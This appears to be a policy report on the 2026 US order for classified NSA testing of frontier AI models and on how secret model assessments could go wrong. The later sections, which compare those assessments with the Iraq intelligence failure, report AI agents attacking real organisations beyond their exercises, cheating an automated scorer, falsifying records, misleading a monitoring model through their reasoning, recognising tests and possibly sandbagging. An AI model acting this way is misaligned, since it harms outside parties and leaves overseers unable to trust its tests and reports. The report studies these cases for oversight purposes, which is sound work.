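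The order gives the government no power to delay a model's release and explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Supporters present it as a modest measure, and the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes it as an "early look" at powerful models that will make the government more aware of security risks. But the order contains no appeal procedure for a developer who thinks the NSA has misjudged a model, and no duty to report the results to Congress. It allows the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which could mean nearly always or nearly never.

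In practice, companies may not feel free to ignore the government's view. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to make Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards, but Malay Mail (2026) reported that the government gave no specific details of its concern. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

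The suspension happened before the new classified process was running, but it shows that the government can act against a model on security grounds without giving its developer detailed evidence. The Brennan Center also points to the Defense Department's decision in February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over how the military could use its models. A federal judge found that decision unconstitutional, but other developers could still reasonably conclude that refusing a voluntary request might hurt them.

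### A framework that only the participants can read

On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the framework on time. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), policymakers and other observers had expected to see details, because the order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

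The next day White House staff went through the framework with companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia. Three people familiar with the discussions said there was no plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director later sent the group a letter declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

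The result is several different kinds of secrecy, and only the first in the table below comes from the order itself.

| Material | Status | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA-led tests and the threshold | Classified | Cleared officials, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| The voluntary framework | Withheld, though the order does not classify it | The government and participating companies |
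| Criteria for choosing trusted partners | Unpublished | Unclear |
| CAISSI's tests of American models | Mostly unpublished | The government and, presumably, the developer. The public sees some scores in reports on Chinese models |
| CAISSI's tests of Chinese models | Partly published | The public |

### Did CAISI stop publishing?

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of these officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies. Some people in the administration thought the order assigned a new group to do work that CAISI already did.

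Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the President's science adviser in June. He supported the NSA's role but asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

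The pause was short or incomplete. On 17 July NIST (2026) released a 21-page report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), also gives hacking-test scores for several named American models, including Mythos Preview, a version of the Anthropic model whose possible misuse had reportedly worried officials in June.

The report gives the public some idea of what a hacking benchmark measures. In one test, ExploitBench, the model receives a copy of the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The copy has a known flaw, and the model also receives the patch that fixes it. The model must then build the most powerful attack it can. Testers repeat this for 41 flaws and check for 16 signs of progress, from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code. Mythos Preview scored 57% of the possible total, GPT-5.5 41%,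 Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%.

On 23 July the centre and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, a week after its release. One test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the American result only as an average for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which was 28.5 steps.

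By early December NIST's list also included an item on GLM-5.3, another Z.ai model, and two guidance documents, one of them a draft open for public comment until February 2027. Since June the centre has published general guidance and reports on Chinese models, but no report devoted to an American model. The Associated Press's claim on 8 November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too strong.

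It is harder to tell how much of this is due to the June instruction. In the year before the order, the entries on NIST's list that named a model also concerned Chinese models. Slow publication has had other causes. A former State Department official who led its AI diplomacy recalled in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them.

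The reports on Chinese models have gaps as well. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick why the centre's latest reports no longer covered propaganda and censorship. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had directed the centre to study both and publish the results as appropriate. Citing press reports, Khanna (2026) also asked why officials had blocked the centre's model assessments and why the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. He requested answers by 1 September.

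### Who directs the centre

CAISI has had little stable leadership to resist such instructions. In April Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job four days after starting it. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House could now soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the President might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

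The change came at an unsettled time at the White House. Susie Wiles had coordinated the many agencies working on AI policy for eight months while she was chief of staff. The White House then had to fill a gap left by staff upheavals, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. When a centre reports to the White House under an informal arrangement, it may be unclear whose instructions the centre should follow and whom Congress should question.

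### The case for secrecy

Officials have said little about the reasons for the secrecy, and the order doesn't explain why the tests are classified. According to Gizmodo, the *Wall Street Journal* linked CAISI's instruction to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. On this view, published results could help attackers by showing them which model is best at a given kind of attack and perhaps which methods get past its safeguards. The NSA might also want to test models on unfixed software flaws or on its own techniques, which it could hardly publish.

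Secrecy also protects the tests. If the questions were public, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would no longer be a good measure of ability. CAISI keeps some of its tests private. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a software test that CAISI wrote and that had not leaked into training data, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. A published threshold would create a similar problem, because a developer could adjust a model to score just below it.

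Companies also have to trust the government with unreleased products. The order requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and developers would probably share less without them, especially in a voluntary system.

These are good reasons to keep test questions, working attacks and details of unreleased models secret, but weaker reasons to withhold overall results. CAISI's July report ranked four models by hacking ability, and the ranking probably wouldn't help an attacker much, since anyone with access to the models could run ExploitBench, which is public. None of these reasons explains why the public can't see the framework, which according to the order covers matters such as confidentiality rules and how companies apply.

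Publishing test results lets any reader notice discrepancies and ask about them. CAISI's July report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of error of 0.9 points. The joint assessment with Britain six days later gives the same model 24% on the same test. The difference may well have an innocent explanation, such as a change in the test settings. Small differences matter more when a model is close to a threshold, because they could decide whether it is covered. If the test and the score are both classified, only a few people can notice such differences.

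### What critics object to

The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, doubts that the agencies can do this work. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials, and the Treasury knows about threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI. The institute also asks what happens if the tests aren't finished within 30 days, or if the testers and the developer disagree about the results. The order would apparently let the developer release the model anyway. The institute also fears that well-connected investors and companies could appeal directly to Trump. It wants Congress to set testing standards and fund an independent authority.

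According to an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, the only companies allowed to see the framework are those taking part, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. The companies being tested therefore know more about the rules than most potential critics do. The article adds that, from what has leaked, the framework does not seem to address many of the main concerns about AI safety.

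The most precise objection comes from Mingyan Liu, who argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides whether a given model meets it. Liu calls this "a concentration of authority with no outside validation". If the director chooses a bad threshold, the director is also the official best placed to discover the mistake.

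Liu overstates the problem in writing that nobody with the relevant technical expertise could catch a mistake. The director has to consult several other officials, and a developer that received the assessment of its model could dispute it. The developer probably knows the model better than the NSA does. But the officials all serve the same President, and the developer has a commercial interest in the result. It might contest a finding that its model is dangerous but has little reason to contest a finding that it is harmless.

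### Research centres as outside assessors

Liu's remedy is to add an assessor with clearances. The Defense Department would designate some of the government's federally funded research and development centres, which universities and nonprofit organisations run under long-term government contracts. Liu names four candidates:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center;
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing;
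- MIT Lincoln Laboratory;
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

All of them have worked on AI and cybersecurity, and they already have the secure buildings and technical staff that classified tests need. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers and have nothing to gain from whether a model is covered. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already has a similar arrangement for cloud services, which independent assessors examine before an agency authorises them. Liu accepts that another step would take time and money but thinks this is manageable. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners, so that others can judge whether a company deserves early access.

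The plan would make the centres more independent of the companies than of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays them. A centre that repeatedly contradicted the NSA might worry about losing its next contract. The Robb-Silberman commission designed its proposed research institute to avoid this problem.

If an assessor told the NSA director that the threshold was wrong and the director kept it, the public would not know, and Congress would know only if someone told it. A small addition to Liu's plan, requiring that the assessor's objections go to the congressional intelligence committees, would make it harder for the director to ignore those objections.

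Britain's AI Security Institute could provide a check that the US government does not fund. It has published extensively on American models, and its work with CAISI on Kimi K3 appeared within days. But it needs developers' cooperation to test the most powerful American models before release. When Axios asked in August whether foreign governments could become trusted partners under the new framework, the White House declined to comment.

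## Would secret judgments about AI models go wrong in the same way?

The NSA's testing process is only a few months old and its results are secret, so even a serious mistake in it might not be public. Evidence of how such judgments go wrong therefore has to come from tests that companies, civilian agencies and outside reviewers have described openly. Some of these testers made errors much like those in the Iraq estimate, but they had ways of finding them that the Iraq analysts lacked.

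Other writers have drawn lessons from Iraq for AI. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, an online essay, argues that a shocking AI accident could give one of several competing factions control of policy, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave control to advocates of invading Iraq. It also argues that people outside the Bush administration deferred too much to officials who had classified evidence. *Intelligence Community Failures*, an unsigned web page, lists Iraq among several cases with lessons for overseeing AI. Neither compares the estimate with tests of AI models, so the comparison below is new, and it is only an argument by analogy.

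### Running the test again

Curveball had been telling his story for four years by the time the CIA questioned him in March 2004. Nobody could find out what he would have told a different interviewer in 2000. A researcher with a copy of an AI model, however, can restart it from the same point as often as necessary and change one fact each time.

Anthropic did this for an alignment assessment that it published in September 2026, after its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations in four incidents, all during hacking exercises that an outside company had built. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company but attacked a real one with almost the same name.

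Opus 4.7 had written in its reasoning that the target was real, so it had not simply mistaken the company for a simulation. The researchers replayed the incident with extra information in the transcript to find out why the model went ahead.

| What the researchers added | Replays in which the model acted against the real company's site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
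| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading pages or data |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Giving the model more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but evidence that the attack was unauthorised stopped most of it. The model had apparently treated anything it could reach as part of the exercise. The Iraq analysts could only guess why Saddam obstructed inspectors, because nobody could rerun his decisions with one condition changed, as was done with the model.

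Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercises and tested several models in it. Mythos 5, which had behaved worst in the real incidents, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. If each figure comes from 150 runs, its margin of error is 6 to 8 percentage points, so Mythos 5 was clearly worse than the other two, which were about equal. But more runs would not remove an error built into the test. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often similar conditions arise in real use.

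Rerunning a model also requires access to it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the model evaluation group METR and the safety group Redwood Research, is an outside account of the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted that model, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible security measure, but it meant that the investigators, like the Iraq analysts, had only a written record to work from.

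Outsiders can check the most when a model is open-weight, because anyone can download it. CAISI ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and another laboratory could repeat the public tests it used. For its hacking tests, CAISI used versions of the American models that had some safeguards switched off and that the public cannot get. In the NSA's process, the test is secret too. A second team with access might find an error there in only a few days, but hardly anyone else could find it.

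### Who checks the test and the model

The Defense HUMINT Service passed on Curveball's reports, assuming that analysts would check them. Checks can be missed in the same way when one organisation writes a test, another runs it and a third supplies the model. The OpenAI agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a program through one specified flaw. METR reports that the people who wrote the test estimated that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into that way. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually ones with impossible tasks.

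Impossible tasks also distort the score. If 35% of tasks are impossible, a model that solves all the others scores 65%, and one that solves half the others scores 32.5%. An official who did not know about the impossible tasks would underestimate both models.

Cheating can make a score too high. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the agents had a general way to work out the test's secret answers within four hours. The agents thought the scorer would check how they had obtained these answers, so they worried that submitting them would fail. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the answers would have counted as real successes. Some agents also falsified parts of the record of what they had done. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts,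 though all the ones it noticed were small and obvious trials.

Testers can guard against some of these problems. CAISI reproduced two of the developer's published results to check that it had set up GLM-5.2 correctly. It also used the compressed version of the model that the developer seems to offer its customers. Such details affect the score. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that the developer had supplied.

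With a closed model, the government depends on the developer to hand over the right version. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training exercises that rewarded it for accepting that it could not complete a task, and one without. In the company's tests, the version without the exercises seemed to behave slightly worse, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

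A government that had tested only the other version could have judged it accurately, but the public never used that version. The White House order makes such a mismatch more likely because it invites developers to ask about models "under development", which may change a good deal before release.

### Taking the model's word for it

Anthropic first reported on its incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It described the three incidents it had found as closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models. It thought Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were part of a simulation. Its evidence was that Claude had regularly written this in its reasoning. In September the company withdrew the claim, writing that it should not have made such strong statements about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said it believed.

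Mythos 5 is the clearest example of the problem. During its exercise it uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The researchers later took the results the model had received from its actions and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, which judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated new evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence, but once it had a plan it explained it away, much as WINPAC's analysts did with the satellite images of a wall across Curveball's supposed route.

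When answering follow-up questions, the model also acknowledged possible harm more often if the researchers described its answer as a private note that operators would not see. It did so 27% of the time, compared with 13% for ordinary follow-up questions.

Mythos 5's written reasoning also misled a monitoring model that Anthropic uses to read transcripts and flag dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions when it could see the reasoning, and about 50% when the researchers removed it. This suggests that testers should judge a model by what it does before they read its explanation. But the explanation was useful in another of the incidents, where the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not written that it had caused harm.

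### What a developer can contest

Iraq correctly denied the American claims about its aluminium tubes, but the CIA treated the denial as a cover story. An AI developer is in a much stronger position because it has the model, its training history and many more test results than the government does, and it can offer to rerun the test.

Whether the developer can use this depends on what the government shows it. The order provides for sharing assessments only "as appropriate". Like many executive orders, it also states that it creates no right enforceable against the government in court. A developer that disputes a finding would therefore have to get officials to cooperate or sue under some other law.

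Developers also know less about their own models than one might expect. Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January 2026, which staff found in August while assembling transcripts for METR to review. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Its tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that had no legitimate solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality.

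Some of a developer's judgments rest on little more than staff opinion. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an essay on the website LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's judgment of how autonomously its model Opus 4.6 could work. The formal tests no longer produced clear results, and according to the essay, the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 people. The respondents may well have been right, but they all worked with the same information and had similar reasons to want the model released.

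### Outside reviews that corrected a company

OpenAI first reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that many were already confident that their own tasks were impossible. Greenblatt notes that some did look for solutions to particular tasks, so OpenAI's first account had some basis. The correction still matters because a company can lock up the answers if agents are stealing them, but if they are trying to fool the scorer, it has reason to doubt its other test results as well.

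The investigators got far more from OpenAI than the CIA got from the BND. Three people spent six days at the company, spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, and read the agents' unedited reasoning. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts selected more broadly, including some they already had, and they substantially revised their report. If the review had ended after the two days originally planned, it would have rested on a much narrower selection.

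But OpenAI still set the dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. METR also acknowledged that it was aware, while writing, that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions. The CIA had a similar worry about pressing the BND too hard over Curveball.

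The investigators also had a problem with no real parallel in the Iraq case. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for them to read themselves, so they had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do much of the analysis. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found that it made errors and adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and could not rule out that it had lied.

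Britain's AI Security Institute, a government tester, has also reported a problem openly. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it disclosed in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. Other testers could learn from that disclosure, but if something similar happened in the NSA's process, classification could prevent the agency from telling them.

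### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave well in a test because it has detected that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding work, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from.

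The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one transcript from a test and one that is not, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The newest model in each company's family did best. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 for Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, and later models may do better. But the researchers asked the models outright, so the scores do not measure how often a model notices a test unprompted, or whether it then behaves differently.

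A model can also register a test without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of six models, researchers could tell test prompts from ordinary ones with fair accuracy by examining the model's internal activity.

It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model remarked too often that it was being tested. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research, and the model was Opus 4.6. Apollo handled unreliable evidence better than the agencies that wrote the Iraq estimate, which relied on a man they had never questioned and still reported high confidence.

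The main worry about a finding of "below the threshold" is that a model might hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic looked for this in Opus 4.6. It had another model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities, and a researcher checked the suspicious ones. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's conclusion that it found no explicit cases.

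A clean sample of 1,000 would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of such transcripts contained a case if the grading model caught every one, or fewer than about 3% if it caught only one in ten. Nobody knows how many it would catch. Mowshowitz also quotes Anthropic's warning that sufficiently subtle sandbagging "could easily go undetected". The sample came from four versions of the model, so it included fewer than 1,000 transcripts from the final one.

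### Doubts that no result could settle

It is reasonable to worry that models recognise tests, but this worry can lead to arguments like the CIA's about the tubes, which the Robb-Silberman commission's *Case Study* called "a theory that almost could not be disproved". People can use test recognition to dismiss evidence against what they already believe, either by the treating good behaviour of a model they think is dangerous as an act for the testers, or by excusing the bad behaviour of one they think is safe by saying it knew nothing was real. Anthropic's simulated exercises leave room for the second argument, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had correctly written that the environment was simulated.

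Simple arithmetic shows how strong the first doubt can reasonably be. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would do serious harm in real use. Suppose also that a harmless model always passes the test, while a harmful one passes 10% of the time if it does not recognise the test and always passes if it does.

| Chance that a harmful model recognises the test | Chance that the model is harmful, after it passes |
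|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 90% | 19% |

If harmful models usually recognise the test, a pass is weak evidence of safety. But on these assumptions, a pass never raises the chance of harm above the original 20%. A reviewer who becomes more worried because a model behaved well repeats the CIA's mistake of treating years of fruitless searches as a sign that Iraq's mobile plants were well hidden. A perfect record might be suspicious if harmless models fail more often than deceptive ones, but the reviewer would need evidence that they do.

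Researchers can also test the excuses directly. Anthropic replayed the moment at which Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. Hints that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the hints. When a line in the transcript stated that the target was on the public internet, the model always abandoned the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model's apparent belief that it was in a simulation therefore does not fully excuse what it did, although a plain statement of fact did change its behavior.

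These experiments work only if the testers decide beforehand what result would change their minds. Otherwise they can always say that the hint was too weak, or that the model recognized it as part of a test.

### Does release expose mistakes?

The invasion of Iraq let Americans search the country and discover that the estimate was wrong. Publishing a model makes a similar check possible with far less effort, since thousands of people can then test it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and within about a month CAISI published results that contradicted the company's description of the model's coding ability.

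Releasing a model is a less reliable way to expose rare behaviour. The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered it by searching its own records, about six months after the finished model became public. That delay is shorter than the nineteen months between the Iraq estimate and the recall of Curveball's reports, but it is long for an industry that replaces its best models several times a year.

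Models that companies keep for their own use do not get this check. OpenAI told METR that the main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model not intended for production. One of Anthropic's incidents also involved an internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5. If a developer has no plans to give such a model to trusted partners, the order's 30-day period of government access never begins, although the developer can still ask for an assessment. An error about an internal model could therefore go uncorrected until the model did something that outsiders noticed, as happened at Hugging Face.

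### A finding of "below the threshold"

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a developer asks the government about a model it is still training. The classified threshold is a score of 50% on a hacking test. The model scores 48%, and the NSA director finds that it is below the threshold. The finding is wrong, because the model should have scored above 50%.

The first chance to catch the error is when the NSA receives the model. The agency might assume the developer has supplied suitable settings, while the developer assumes the agency will work them out. If poor settings lower the score by 5 to 10%, as a missing prompt did for GLM-5.2 in mathematics, the correct score would be between about 50.5% and 53%. Repeating the test with the same settings would make the wrong figure look more precise. To catch the error, the agency would have to try other settings or have another team set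 up the model independently.

Next, the testers report to the director. The Iraq estimate called Curveball "credible" without mentioning that no American had questioned him. The testers' summary could likewise give only the words "below the threshold" and leave out how close the score was, which version the agency tested, and how many of the tasks were possible. A director who knew the score was within two points of the threshold might ask for another test.

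The finding could then seem better supported than it is. The Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House might each repeat it in their own papers, and a bank or a member of Congress could easily mistake one test for three separate assessments. Readers need to know who ran the model, just as readers of the estimate needed to know how many of its sources were really Curveball.

Officials might also draw conclusions that the test does not support, a form of the layering that made the chemical weapons judgment look firm. For example, a finding of "below the threshold" does not cover biological weapons or how capable the model will be once its training is complete. Officials who shortened the finding to "the government found no danger" would go well beyond the evidence.

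One of the officials whom the director must consult might notice that many of the tasks are impossible. INR could print its objection in the Iraq estimate. The order, by contrast, requires consultation but does not mention recording disagreement, though the unpublished framework may. The official would also have to persuade the same director who chose the threshold.

Finally, suppose the NSA discovers the fault a year later. It would have to warn everyone who had relied on the finding. The Defense HUMINT Service failed to do this properly after it declared a defector a fabricator. The NSA would also have to check every other model it had tested in the same way. A faulty test could produce errors about several companies' models at once, whereas Curveball's lies damaged judgments about one country's weapons. But the agency could retest all the models if it had kept the right versions, and it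 might have corrected findings within weeks. The order sets no procedure for withdrawing a finding.

### If the error were a false alarm

The Iraq estimate was a false alarm, and a test could also produce a false alarm about a model. If a model cheated to get the answers and the scorer counted them, it might appear to be above the threshold even though it could not do the hacking. Because the process is voluntary, a false alarm should in principle do little harm, but it could do more in practice, as Anthropic found in June when the Commerce Department restricted access to two of its models.

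| | False reassurance | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq example | In November 1990 the agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s | In October 2002 most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme |
| Possible causes in a model test | Poor settings, impossible tasks, sandbagging, an early version | Cheating that the scorer accepts, or bad behaviour because the model knows that the test is simulated |
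| Who has a reason to object | Independent testers and officials responsible for defending computer networks | The developer |
| How it might come to light | Outsiders test the released model, or someone uses it in an attack | The developer reruns the test, if it learns enough about it |

A false alarm that keeps a model off the market could be especially hard to correct. Nobody outside the company could show that the model was harmless, and if the company restricted access to it, even its own staff might stop studying it. A false judgment that a model is safe is more likely to be discovered, but perhaps only after someone has been harmed.

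One kind of error can also lead to the other. The mistake of 1990 was one reason analysts demanded evidence that Iraq did *not* have weapons. Officials who remember the incidents of summer 2026 might demand the same kind of proof from AI developers.

A government may reasonably decide to treat a powerful AI model as dangerous until someone shows otherwise, particularly if the precaution causes only a few weeks' delay. But it should describe this as a precaution. If officials instead report that tests have *shown* the model to be dangerous, people who cannot see the tests will think the evidence is stronger than it is.
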